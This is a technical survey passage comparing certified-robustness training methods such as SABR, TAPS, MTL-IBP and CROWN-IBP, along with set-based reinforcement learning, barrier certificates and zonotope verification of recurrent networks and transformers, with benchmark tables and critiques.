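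On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR further reduces the influence of the bounds by shrinking the interval after every ReLU. Mao and colleagues multiplied these intervals by 0.8. The shrunken intervals can exclude values that the network produces even for inputs in the small box.

### TAPS: intervals first, attacks later

TAPS splits the network instead of the input set. IBP encloses the values after the first few layers in a box, and PGD then searches this box for the point that is worst for the remaining layers. Write g for those remaining layers. The loss is

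ln(1 + Σ exp(aᵢ)), with aᵢ the largest value of gᵢ(z) − gₜ(z) that an attack finds for z in the box.

Each wrong class gets its own attack because a certificate has to rule out every wrong class. The box contains unreachable points, which makes the estimate too high, but the attack may miss the worst point, which makes it too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

TAPS resembles COLT, but COLT freezes the early layers before it attacks the later ones. TAPS trains both parts together by connecting the gradient of the attack to that of the interval bounds, as De Palma describes. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR by starting from SABR's small box.

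The best split point depends on the radius. A CNN7 has six ReLU layers. Mao and colleagues used attacks for five of them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but only for the last one on MNIST at 0.3.

### MTL-IBP and CC-IBP: weighted averages

De Palma and co-workers proposed two simpler mixtures in 2024. Let aᵢ be the logit difference fᵢ − fₜ at the attack point, and dᵢ the IBP upper bound on the same difference. MTL-IBP averages the two losses:

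(1 − α) · ln(1 + Σ exp(aᵢ)) + α · ln(1 + Σ exp(dᵢ)).

CC-IBP averages the logit differences first and then computes a single loss:

ln(1 + Σ exp((1 − α)aᵢ + αdᵢ)).

Take an image with one wrong class. An attack finds a difference of −1, the true maximum is 0.5, and IBP gives a bound of 3. With α = 0.1, the losses are:

| Quantity | Loss |
|---|---|
| At the attack point | 0.31 |
| CC-IBP | 0.44 |
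| MTL-IBP | 0.59 |
| True worst case | 0.97 |
| IBP | 3.05 |

Both mixtures are below the true worst-case loss, so neither is an upper bound. The network misclassifies some allowed input, but both mixed losses are fairly low. SABR can also underestimate the worst-case loss if the worst point is outside its small box, and TAPS can if its attack misses the worst point. In this example, MTL-IBP would match the true worst-case loss at α = 0.24 and CC-IBP at α = 0.375, but the right α differs between images, and computing it would require solving the verification problem.

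α also has a different meaning in the two losses. In the example, a small change in the IBP bound affects the MTL-IBP loss 2.7 times as much as the CC-IBP loss. This is consistent with De Palma's settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where α is 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.01 for CC-IBP.

None of this affects the soundness of the final certificate, because the verifier computes sound bounds over the full set B(x, ε) from the finished weights, without using any value from training. If the training loss underestimated the worst-case loss, the verifier certifies fewer images, but it never certifies an image wrongly.

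### Expressive losses

De Palma and co-workers described what these losses have in common. They call a loss with a setting α between 0 and 1 expressive if

- it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the loss from the bounds at α = 1,
- it stays between these two losses for every other α, and
- it rises continuously and never falls as α increases.

MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and SABR are expressive, meaning they can move continuously between attacks and interval bounds. SABR does this by varying λ. TAPS can only move between them in steps of whole layers. De Palma attributes much of the success of recent methods to expressivity, because it lets researchers choose exactly how much the bounds influence training.

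The chosen settings differ greatly between radii. For CC-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.01 at 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. Even with the smaller α, a very loose bound can dominate the average. The attacks at 2/255 also covered 2.1 times the radius to be certified. Points outside B(x, ε) can have a higher loss than any allowed input, so the attack part of the training loss is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true worst case.

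### CTBENCH: the same conditions for every method

Papers on these methods used different schedules, verifiers and amounts of tuning, and often copied competing methods' results from earlier work. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the methods in one library to make the comparison fairer. Every certified method uses a CNN7, the initialisation and penalties of Shi and colleagues, and the same verifier. They also corrected the handling of batch normalisation in earlier code, which could change the statistics between the attack and the loss computation in a single training step.

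For each method, they searched over the weight penalty, the training radius, the balance between ordinary and robust loss, and the method's own settings. They chose the combination with the highest certified accuracy. Each cell shows standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
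| CROWN-IBP | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Mixing in attacks improves certified accuracy much more at small radii than at large ones. MTL-IBP certifies 8.4 points more than IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 7.9 points more on TinyImageNet. At the large radii, the best method certifies only 0.15 points more than IBP on MNIST and 0.13 points more on CIFAR-10, though standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 improves by nearly 6 points.

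Tuning explains part of the reported advantage of newer methods over IBP. On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, earlier papers reported 93.10% certified accuracy for IBP. The new library reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% with further tuning. The best newer method improved by only about 0.3 points, so it lost most of its lead over IBP.

Mao and colleagues found that at small radii, networks with looser interval bounds had higher certified accuracy. Accuracy fell consistently as propagation tightness (τ) rose, and the best networks had τ close to 0. At large radii, all the networks had much higher τ, with no clear relation to certified accuracy.

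Counts of unstable neurons fit this pattern. Mao and colleagues sampled inputs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and found that at least 0.97% of neurons were unstable in the IBP network and at least 1.53% in the MTL-IBP network. Interval bounds gave upper limits of 1.26% and 3.42%. MTL-IBP therefore leaves the verifier to resolve many more neurons whose state IBP cannot determine.

The six methods also fail on many of the same images. On MNIST at 0.3, none of the six networks could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures were independent, the expected number would be about zero. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult. All six methods rely on intervals, so a shared limitation of interval training could also contribute.

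### Trade-off curves instead of single results

Mao and colleagues selected for certified accuracy, which sometimes lowered standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead compared trade-off curves called Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

Their 300 training runs for each method and benchmark came from three automated searches, which used earlier results to choose the next combination of settings. Running branch-and-bound on every network would have taken too long, so the searches estimated certified accuracy with IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. Only networks selected from the resulting Pareto fronts were checked with the complete verifier αβ-CROWN, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

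The table lists the CNN7 networks with the highest reported certified accuracy for each method. Each cell shows standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 49.73 / 34.78 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 79.90 / 64.49 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
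| MTL-IBP | 79.10 / 64.61 | 51.87 / 35.74 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

SABR gained the most on TinyImageNet, where its certified accuracy is 7.9 points higher and its standard accuracy 10 points higher than Mao and colleagues reported. These gains came from tuning alone, so the earlier gap of nearly 7 points between SABR and MTL-IBP was weak evidence of a difference between the methods themselves. At small radii, the fronts show that SABR does better where standard accuracy matters most, while MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy.

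At 8/255, the four methods are within one point in certified accuracy and all contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are even among the best choices at higher standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled, with only marginal gains since the first IBP training. On MNIST at 0.3, the best IBP network reached 94.00%, slightly ahead of SABR and MTL-IBP.

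Each search picks the best of many single runs, so luck affects its results somewhat. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the selected settings with three random seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.5 points, and some settings were no longer on the Pareto front. Differences of a few tenths of a point are therefore weak evidence that one leading method is better than another.

A larger problem is that researchers in this field usually tune on the test images, so the reported accuracy partly reflects settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main experiments to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The new fronts were worse than the old ones throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Setting images aside may also have left fewer for training, which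 could explain part of the drop. Even so, the published accuracies probably overestimate accuracy on new images. This includes the results of Mao and colleagues and of De Palma, who also tuned on the evaluation images.

### Distillation from adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks have higher standard accuracy than certified ones, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. De Palma tried to transfer some of that accuracy by distillation, which trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. Both are CNN7 networks. The teacher first gets ordinary adversarial training, and the student then trains on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differing from the teacher.

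The penalty compares features, the values just before the last affine layer. For feature j, let hⱼ be the student's value at the attack point, [lⱼ, uⱼ] its IBP interval, and tⱼ the teacher's value for the unperturbed image. De Palma shrinks the interval towards the attack value with the same α as in CC-IBP:

lⱼ′ = (1 − α)hⱼ + αlⱼ and uⱼ′ = (1 − α)hⱼ + αuⱼ.

The penalty is the average over all features of max((lⱼ′ − tⱼ)², (uⱼ′ − tⱼ)²), multiplied by 5. For example, if hⱼ is 1, tⱼ is 2 and the interval is [0, 5], then α = 0.5 shrinks the interval to [0.5, 3]. The lower end is farther from tⱼ, at a distance of 1.5, so the maximum for this feature is 2.25. With α = 0.01, the interval shrinks to [0.99, 1.04], so the penalty mainly pulls the attacked features towards the teacher's.

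The results are averages over six runs, with standard and certified accuracy in percent. ImageNet64 is a reduced-resolution version of the 1,000-class ImageNet collection.

| Setting | CC-IBP | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

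At the small radii, both accuracies improve by more than the spread between runs. At 8/255, only the gain in standard accuracy is clear. On the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for a student but only 1.2% for the teacher. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results, so the student seems to benefit from the teacher's robust features and not just from a second source of labels.

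Better tuning can achieve much the same results as distillation. One of the SABR networks that Kaulen and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 81.96% standard and 64.11% certified accuracy without distillation. Its standard accuracy is 0.4 points above De Palma's average, and its certified accuracy is 0.3 points below. On TinyImageNet, distillation gives higher standard accuracy, but the tuned MTL-IBP network has 3 points higher certified accuracy. Distillation might also improve the tuned networks, but neither study tests that.

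The highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in these studies are about 64.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.7% at 8/255 and 30.7% on TinyImageNet. SortNet, a different kind of network that limits by design how much its output can change with the input, does better at 8/255. De Palma lists it at 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy. Its lead of nearly 5 points is larger than any difference between tuned ReLU methods at that radius. But at 2/255 its certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

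### CROWN-IBP with a free choice of tightness

These rankings cannot show whether looser or tighter bounds train better networks, because SABR, TAPS, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP all use the same relaxation and neither benchmark includes a method that trains on zonotopes or full DeepPoly bounds. At small radii, these four methods beat plain IBP by reducing the influence of its bounds, which suggests that IBP's looseness harms training there. Attacks reduce that harm with less computation than tighter bounds would need.

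Comparing IBP with CROWN-IBP comes closest to a test of tightness. Mao and colleagues found CROWN-IBP 1.1 points ahead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 2.7 points behind at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues let the search decide how much of the tighter bound to keep. They mixed the losses from the two bounds instead of the bounds themselves, with a weight β on the CROWN-IBP loss. β always started at 1 and could fall to any value between 0 and 1 as ε rose. For each benchmark they list three networks from the front, one from each end and one from the middle:

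| Benchmark | Final β for the three networks |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.874, 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.058, 0.009, 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.75, 0.629, 0.69 |

The last network in each row has the highest certified accuracy. At radius 2/255, this network used only the tighter bound through the end of training, while at 8/255 it ended training with interval bounds alone. Kaulen and colleagues also found that β was among the settings that most influenced certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. High values worked better at the smaller radius, and values near zero were essential at the larger one.

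This is unusually good evidence that tighter bounds can help, because the search could have returned to interval bounds at 2/255 and did not. The best CROWN-IBP network there has 5 points more certified accuracy and 7 points more standard accuracy than the best IBP network. That gap is ten times the largest standard deviation between seeds. The CROWN-IBP search took 318 hours, compared with 96 for IBP, but both used the same number of runs, so the extra time went into computing the bounds and not into trying more settings.

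These results do not isolate the effect of β, because other settings changed along with it and Kaulen and colleagues did not retrain the best networks with only β altered. They also switched off loss fusion on CIFAR-10, which may explain part of the improvement over the CROWN-IBP results of Mao and colleagues. On TinyImageNet the search kept a high β, yet CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was only 0.4 points higher than IBP's, and its standard accuracy was lower.

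The usual recipe may also put the tighter bound at a disadvantage. The penalties of Shi and colleagues push a network towards narrow intervals, which matter less with a tighter relaxation. At 2/255, the three CROWN-IBP networks were trained with penalty weights between 0 and 0.19, and the three IBP networks with weights between 0.24 and 0.74. On TinyImageNet, reducing the weight below its usual value consistently improved CROWN-IBP. A benchmark that applies the standard weight to every method therefore favours intervals.

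CROWN-IBP remains 3.7 points behind MTL-IBP in certified accuracy at 2/255, so adding attacks to interval training helped more than tightening the final pass. The two changes can be combined, because an expressive loss can use any sound bound at its upper end. None of these three studies tested combining an attack with CROWN-IBP, DeepPoly or zonotope bounds.

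## Evidence from control, reinforcement learning and sequence models

The experiments so far all used image classifiers, most of them with hundreds or thousands of inputs. A network that steers a drone may have six inputs and under a hundred hidden neurons, so zonotopes take little compute. Bounds can also get looser over time, because a controller's output at one moment changes its input at the next. Recurrent networks, which process text word by word, have the same problem. Small networks and accumulating looseness should both favour tighter abstractions. But a study can only show that tightness causes an improvement if it runs the same training procedure with both intervals and zonotopes.

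### Set-based reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) builds on DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains two networks. The actor receives the state of a system, such as a drone's altitude and speed, and returns an action. The critic estimates the total future reward of taking that action in that state, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates.

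The set-based version assumes that sensor errors can shift each coordinate of the state by up to ε:

1. Enclose the possible states in a zonotope with one generator of length ε per coordinate.
2. Push this zonotope through the actor, which gives a zonotope of actions, and carry out the action at its centre.
3. Push the states and actions together through the critic, and train the critic on the loss below.
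4. Train the actor to raise the critic's estimate at the centre and to shrink the set of actions.

The critic's loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln(d),

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, d is the width of that set, y is the target reward and η is a weight. A cheaper variant uses sets only in the actor.

The loss uses ln(d) in place of the F-radius of set-based classification, so if a looser domain widened every output set by the same factor, the penalty would change by a constant and its gradient would stay the same. Unlike the F-radius, the penalty is also equal for an interval and a zonotope with the same bounds. This loss would therefore suit a test of intervals against zonotopes, but Wendl and colleagues did not train with intervals. Their sets also cover only one time step during training, so bounding errors accumulate over time only during verification.

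The experiments covered four tasks: holding a drone at a set altitude (two state variables), balancing a pendulum (two), driving around an obstacle (four) and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane (six). The actor and critic each had 96 hidden neurons. The baselines were ordinary DDPG, three methods that train on attacked observations, and RORL, which smooths the networks with adversarial examples. The comparison used a tool called CORA to enclose every state the system could reach and compute a guaranteed lower bound on the total reward.

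Set-based agents could be verified at radii up to nine times as large as those for the other agents. Training on attacks made agents resistant to the same attacks, but did not improve their guaranteed reward over ordinary training. The actor-only variant gave the best guarantees at large radii. At small radii it could do worse than ordinary training, and the drone it controlled reached the target altitude more slowly.

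CORA itself uses zonotopes, which could favour zonotope training, so the researchers also tried three other tools on the driving task. These are the verification times in seconds:

| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 20.7 |
| JuliaReach | failed | 4.5 |
| NNV | failed | 1,903 |

The set-based agent is easier to verify with every tool, so its advantage does not depend on CORA. None of the baselines penalises the size of a guaranteed output set. The experiments show that such a penalty helps, but a penalty computed with intervals might have helped just as much.

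The largest system with a guarantee is the six-variable drone. Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but no available tool could verify its dynamics. The set-based controller did better than the others under noise and attacks. Training it took nearly eight times as long as ordinary training. The actor-only variant took less than twice as long on the smaller tasks for which they report times.

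### Barrier certificates

A network can also serve as the proof that a system is safe. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a network B that takes a state and returns one number. B is a barrier certificate if

- B is positive at every unsafe state,
- B is zero or negative at every starting state, and
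- B is decreasing along the system's motion wherever B = 0.

To become unsafe, a trajectory would have to cross B = 0 from below, and the third condition rules this out.

The loss adds up the violations of the three conditions, measured with sound zonotope bounds. For the first condition, the term is max(0, m − l), where l is the lower bound of B over the unsafe states and m is a small positive margin. Training stops when the total loss reaches zero, which proves the certificate.

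The third condition is the hardest to check because the set where B = 0 changes during training. At every step, the program splits the state space into pieces and discards those where the bounds exclude B = 0. The zonotopes for the states and for B share noise variables, so the equation B = 0 also restricts the states within each remaining piece. Intervals don't share noise variables, so switching to them would change this procedure as well as the bounds.

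Kranzlmüller and colleagues used set-based training on 13 test systems with two to nine state variables, and found a valid certificate for every system from each of ten random initialisations. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in every run on ten systems and in 70 to 90% of runs on the other three. Two other tools, SynNBC and PRoTECT, solved five and six systems respectively. On a linear system with eight variables, set-based training took 1.0 second on average and FOSSIL took 47.7. The paper calls FOSSIL consistently slower, but the paper's timings show that FOSSIL was faster on four systems, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.0.

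The networks are tiny. Eight of the 13 certificates consist of a single affine layer, including those for every system with more than three variables. Intervals are exact for one affine function on a box, so zonotopes have no advantage over them when checking the first two conditions for these certificates. The largest certificates with nonlinear layers have ten hidden neurons. For nonlinear systems, the program uses interval arithmetic to bound the motion itself.

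The study has no version trained entirely on intervals, but it varies tightness by splitting the state space more finely. On a three-variable system, with a certificate of eight hidden neurons, training never succeeded with one round of eight splits but succeeded in all ten runs with two rounds. On a system with exponential dynamics and a deeper network, successes rose from zero to nine out of ten runs. On a four-variable linear system with the deeper network, they fell from four to three. Tighter enclosures clearly helped in the first two cases. But because a zero loss also serves as the proof, they may have helped by making a good network easier to verify rather than by guiding training to a better one.

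### Training controllers with interval analysis

In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) train controllers that keep a system inside a chosen region forever. If the region is a box, the system stays inside as long as its motion never points outwards on any face, and interval bounds can check this.

Many systems have no suitable box. Suppose x₁ is a position, x₂ is its velocity, and both range over [−1, 1]. At the corner (1, 1), the position is increasing, so the system leaves the box whatever force the controller applies. Adding the condition |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1 removes this corner, and the force −2x₁ − 3x₂ keeps the system inside the remaining hexagon.

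The method treats combinations such as x₁ + x₂ as extra coordinates with their own intervals, and uses the known relations between coordinates to tighten them. This recovers some of the dependence that a zonotope would represent. The network's bounds come from CROWN, whose linear form captures how the controller responds to the state, so the result provides little evidence about plain IBP. Harapanahalli and Coogan report no version that bounds the network with IBP or zonotopes.

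They compared their method with FI-ODE, which trains first and verifies afterwards, on a three-variable model of a Segway with 2% uncertainty in each physical parameter. Their method took 150 seconds, most of it spent compiling the program, and FI-ODE took 2,758 seconds. But the region their method guaranteed had about a hundredth of the volume of FI-ODE's. They suspect this is because FI-ODE can shape its region during training, while theirs was fixed in advance.

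Their largest example is a line of 28 vehicles with 56 state variables, which took about 25 minutes including setup. All the vehicles share one controller with six inputs and 96 hidden neurons, so adding vehicles enlarges the system but not the controller. Interval analysis can evidently handle many more state variables than the nine in the barrier experiments, but the tasks are too different to rank the methods.

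### RNN-Guard and InterZono

A recurrent network reads a sequence one frame (usually a word) at a time. At each step it combines the new frame with a hidden state that summarises the earlier ones, typically through tanh or sigmoid functions. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can perturb the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The attacker can shift every embedding in a text at once, by up to ε in each coordinate, whereas earlier certified methods allowed changes to only one word.

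This larger set of inputs widens the range of values entering each tanh, which makes linear relaxations less precise. The band between two lines parallel to the chord that enclose tanh is about 3.5 times as high on [−2, 2] as on [−1, 1]. The hidden state then carries the error into the next step.

InterZono reduces this error by intersecting the zonotope with a second enclosure, which after each tanh is a box with the function's exact range over the current bounds. The box removes the slight widening of the output range that the chord's slope causes. InterZono keeps the tighter bounds for the next relaxation, along with the zonotope's record of dependence. In a plain tanh network, its bounds are never looser than those of IBP, which an ordinary zonotope does not guarantee.

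Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on certification by analysing the same networks with both domains. The table gives certified accuracy in percent on two collections of reviews. LSTM and GRU are recurrent networks that multiply several signals at each step, and the number after each name is how many hidden units the network has.

| Network | Rotten Tomatoes, zonotope | Rotten Tomatoes, InterZono | Yelp, zonotope | Yelp, InterZono |
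|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-32 | 6.80 | 14.81 | 15.67 | 27.37 |
| LSTM-64 | 5.79 | 10.58 | 14.32 | 22.60 |
| GRU-32 | 17.38 | 17.83 | 21.69 | 22.07 |
| GRU-64 | 17.14 | 18.18 | 28.81 | 29.44 |

InterZono adds 5 to 12 points on the LSTMs and about one point or less on the GRUs, and takes at most about a fifth more time. The four Yelp networks have exactly the same standard accuracies as those trained with RNN-Guard, so training had probably already adapted them to InterZono, which would favour it as the certifier.

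The differences between training methods are much larger. These are certified accuracies in percent on Rotten Tomatoes at ε = 0.03, when every word can change:

| Training | RNN-32 | LSTM-32 | GRU-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 49.82 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Cert-RNN | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| RNN-Guard | 65.29 | 65.29 | 64.58 |

Cert-RNN also trains on zonotopes, but against changes to a single word, and this weaker attacker is probably the main reason it fails here. Zhang and colleagues did not train with intervals or ordinary zonotopes while perturbing every word, so the effect of InterZono on training is unknown.

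The certified figures also conflict with the paper's own attack results. A strong adaptive attack reduced the accuracy of the RNN-Guard LSTM-32 to 56.80%, although 65.29% of its test texts were supposedly certified as robust. Accuracy under attack is below certified accuracy for all eight RNN-Guard networks in that test, by 2 to 40 percentage points. This cannot happen if the certifier is sound and both tests use the same texts and radius. Either the two tests used different settings, which the paper does not mention, or one set of results is wrong. RNN-Guard networks were still more accurate under attack than networks trained with any other method, so the training probably improves robustness, but the exact certified accuracies are unreliable.

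The largest networks here have 64 hidden units. One pass through the Yelp training data took almost 15 hours for the LSTM-64, compared with 140 seconds for ordinary training.

### Why transformers are difficult for zonotopes

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use attention instead of a hidden state. For each word, attention computes a score for every word in the text, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the words' values. The scores and the average both require multiplying uncertain quantities together.

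A product of two affine forms is not an affine form. For example, (1 + e₁)(1 − e₁) equals 1 − e₁², which lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic multiplies [0, 2] by [0, 2] and gets [0, 4]. Zonotope arithmetic cancels the two linear terms, but gets [0, 2] if it replaces e₁² with a new noise variable between −1 and 1. Bounding e₁² by [0, 1] instead recovers the exact range. But two forms with 1,000 generators each produce a million products of noise variables, which the analysis has to store or merge into a looser error term.

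Softmax turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The division requires a positive sum, but a zonotope can include negative values for an exponential. On [−2, 2], the band with the smallest area reaches down to −2.9. A flatter band can keep the lower bound at zero, but that increases the band's height from 3.0 to 5.9.

The weights also depend on each other, since one can rise only if others fall. With two scores in [−1, 1], each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88, so intervals allow their sum to be anywhere from 0.24 to 1.76. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) preserves some of this dependence by computing each weight from differences between scores. Its sets allow products of noise variables, and all the weights share the same variables.

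*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact worst case for a weighted average when only an interval is known for each score. In that worst case, every score is at one end of its interval, and after sorting the values, the program has to check only about as many combinations as there are words. No sound bound from the score intervals alone can be tighter, so further improvement requires other information, such as the correlations between scores, which zonotopes can supply. The paper's verifier improved certification for small attention models on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

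### Transformer certification and its limits

DeepT, introduced by Bonaert, Dimitrov and co-workers in 2021, certifies transformers with multi-norm zonotopes, in which some noise variables share a limit on their combined size instead of each ranging separately from −1 to 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes DeepT as work on faster and more precise certification. DeepT analyses networks that are already trained, so it does not compare zonotope training with interval training.

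Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, use a more expressive domain. Like the hybrid zonotopes used for safe training, it restricts some noise variables to −1 or 1, and it also allows linear equations between the noise variables. Such a set can represent a ReLU exactly, but as with those hybrid zonotopes, finding its bounds requires a mixed-integer program.

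They replace this program with a bound that gradient descent can improve. If the noise variables satisfy Ae = b, then for any multiplier Λ the lower bound is

c + Λb − Σ|G − ΛA|, with the sum running over all noise variables.

For example, if z = e₁ + e₂ and the equation is e₁ + e₂ = 0, then z is always 0. Ignoring the equation (Λ = 0) gives a lower bound of −2, Λ = 0.5 gives −1, and Λ = 1 gives the exact value, 0. Every multiplier gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time.

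The formula treats a variable that can only be −1 or 1 as if it could take any value in between, so the bounds lose much of the precision that these variables were meant to add. Winninger and colleagues acknowledge that the over-approximation may be excessive and that the method is not yet usable for large language models. They do not train or certify any networks.

The largest recurrent networks that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023 had 64 hidden units. They considered it extremely hard to extend existing certified defences even to the base version of BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 110 million parameters.
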